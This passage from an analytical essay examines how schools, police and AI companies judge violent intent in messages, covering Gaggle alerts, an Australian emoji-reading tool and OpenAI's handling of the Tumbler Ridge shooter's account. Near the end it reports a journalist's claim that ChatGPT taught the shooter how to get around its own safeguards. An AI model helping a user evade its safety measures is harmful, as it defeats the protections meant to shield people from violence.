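The message was alarming on its own, and an adult who saw only that line would have had good reason to read the rest of the chat, which showed that she was answering a tease. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, which leaves little time to read the rest of a chat first. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". He has a commercial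 reason to blame the school, but his point is sound, because a software alert does not have to lead to a night in jail.

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle reported more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. About a third of the alerts were worth attention, far more than the 1% in the calculation above, but the software also looks for more common problems, such as signs of self-harm, so the figure doesn't show how many students were planning violence. School officials say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Preventing even a few deaths would be a great benefit, though it is hard to know how many of these threats an adult would have noticed anyway.

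The consequences of an alert matter as much as how often alerts are wrong. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that in a Vancouver, Washington, school district, Gaggle alerts flagged nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of the total. One had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in the district, said alerts gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. A chat with a counsellor is a tolerable result of a false alarm, although the student may write less freely afterwards.

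In Polk County, Florida, by contrast, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a law on mental health emergencies. Some of those may have saved lives, but Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic, not helpful. The number of hospitalisations doesn't measure how often the alerts were right, because it reflects what adults decided to do.

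Some messages call for a firmer response. In September 2025, a 13-year-old in Florida asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class, and police arrested him after an alert from Gaggle. Deepfake Watch's *AI Surveillance Turns US Classrooms Into Crime Scenes* reports that he said he was "trolling" a friend. His explanation is believable, but he had specified a victim and a setting, and the attack could have come in his next class. An adult had to find him at once and check whether he had a weapon. Whether police also needed to arrest him depends on what that check found.

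### The Australian emoji tool

In October 2025 Krissy Barrett, the commissioner of the Australian Federal Police, announced that her officers were working with Microsoft on a prototype AI tool to interpret emoji and the slang of Generations Z and Alpha in encrypted communications and chat groups (Barrett 2025, *National Press Club address by AFP Commissioner Krissy Barrett*). The tool is meant to find "sadistic online exploitation" and help police reach children sooner. The offenders, mostly boys and young men, pressure girls into hurting themselves or others and gain status in their groups by sharing the results. Police had identified 59 alleged offenders in Australia.

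The case for such a tool is strong, because a child may be in danger while officers try to work out what a chat means. The risk depends on how officers use the tool. If they already have a suspect's 50,000 messages and use it to choose which to read first, harmful messages may be fairly common among them, and a wrong translation mostly wastes time. If they scanned teenagers' chats in general, they would face the same base-rate problem as with the million messages.

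Finding the right chat would also not show which members are offenders. These groups force victims to produce the material, so an alarming message may come from a girl acting under threat. If a group invents a code that isn't in the model's training data, the tool may miss it or confuse it with ordinary slang. As with the FBI agents who asked chatbots about "86", an officer should treat the output as a lead and check it against what people in the chat went on to do.

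### Tumbler Ridge

Needless action can do harm, as in the school cases, but the attack in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, shows what can happen when a company identifies a dangerous user and does too little. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself, according to the broadcaster DW. Police said about 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

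OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to the Canadian minister for AI. An automated system had detected the account, and people reviewed it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the company's threshold for telling the police. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

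About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to press reports summarised by Edelson, a law firm campaigning on the case, in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI denies this. British Columbia has also sued the company in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

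OpenAI had reason to be cautious about reporting users. It told the *Globe and Mail* that doing so too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced. The Tennessee girl's experience shows that this harm is real, but it is small compared with eight deaths. It also results from how officers respond, and they could instead visit quietly or call the family.

Hindsight makes the decision look easier than it was. The public knows about the one banned user who became a killer, but not how many others wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. Reporting them all would have led to a great many pointless police visits if there were 10,000 of them, but an acceptable number if there were 50. Without that number, outsiders can't say how predictable the attack was.

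Still, the base-rate calculation does not excuse the decision. It describes raw flags on ordinary messages, whereas an automated system had flagged this account and human reviewers had considered it bad enough to ban. The chance of real danger must be much higher among such accounts than among all flagged messages. Requiring an imminent threat was also a poor test, because an attack eight months away is not imminent but leaves plenty of time to intervene. Nobody knows whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

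Banning someone is a sensible response to misuse, but it didn't make her less dangerous, and she was able to use another account. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that an American journalist who obtained some of her conversations says ChatGPT taught her how to get around its own safeguards. If so, the protections in the chatbot's replies failed as well.

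OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not told the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". By then OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals. O'Leary wrote that reviewers now recognise that a user may be dangerous even if they haven't mentioned a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behaviour experts help with difficult cases, and under the new rules the company would report the account it banned in 2025. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

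In October 2026 OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Among hundreds of millions of users, 200 might be too few, too many or about right. To judge, we would need to know how many accounts the reviewers considered, what the police found, and how many of the users the reviewers decided not to report later turned violent. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which could include these figures.

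In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the weapons used in them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Like safe completions, this rule is based on the content of the answer, so historians will get less detail too. Another rule depends on inferred intent. If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI is also working on applying the stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even without such signs. These responses are mild, so they do not need strong evidence, but a teenager whose dark jokes are treated as warning signs may never learn why ChatGPT became more cautious.

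### Which court safeguards carry over

Courts have developed safeguards over centuries to limit mistakes about intent. Some suit a company or a school, but few work unchanged when a reply is due in seconds.

**Context** carries over best from courts to other settings. A model can consider the whole conversation without delaying its reply, and a school official can read the messages before the alarming one. That alone might have kept the Tennessee girl out of jail. Gathering wider context intrudes on privacy, which courts usually control through warrants. A company may judge one joke better after searching a year of someone's private chats, but it will also have read a great deal that was none of its business.

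**A chance to explain** means a clarifying question in a chat. Asking one works better for a vague instruction than for suspected violence, where a chatbot usually can't check the answer. Warning a suspected attacker before calling the police could also be dangerous. He should instead get his chance to explain when officers or a counsellor reach him, before anyone decides to punish him. Waylon Bailey told the detective who came to his house that his zombie post was a joke, but the detective arrested him anyway.

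**A standard of proof that rises with the penalty** can guide the choice among the seven responses. In American law, police can ask questions on very little evidence but need probable cause to arrest someone, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A company could likewise require little evidence to ask a user questions, more to ban them, and still more to report them. But a report differs from a punishment because it can start an investigation that clears the person. A company can reasonably report someone on evidence that would never support a conviction, as long as the police treat the report as a reason to find out more. Where police arrest people before investigating, the company should require stronger evidence, although it will then fail to report more cases in which someone is in real danger.

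An appeal is useful against a decision whose effects can last for months, such as the loss of an account or a suspension from school. The user has to know what the decision was based on, and a person who can reverse it has to see the original message with its emoji. An appeal makes little sense for a single refused answer, since the user can rephrase the request faster than anyone could review it. A police visit is over before anyone could hear an appeal, so the checks have to happen while someone is deciding whether to call the police.
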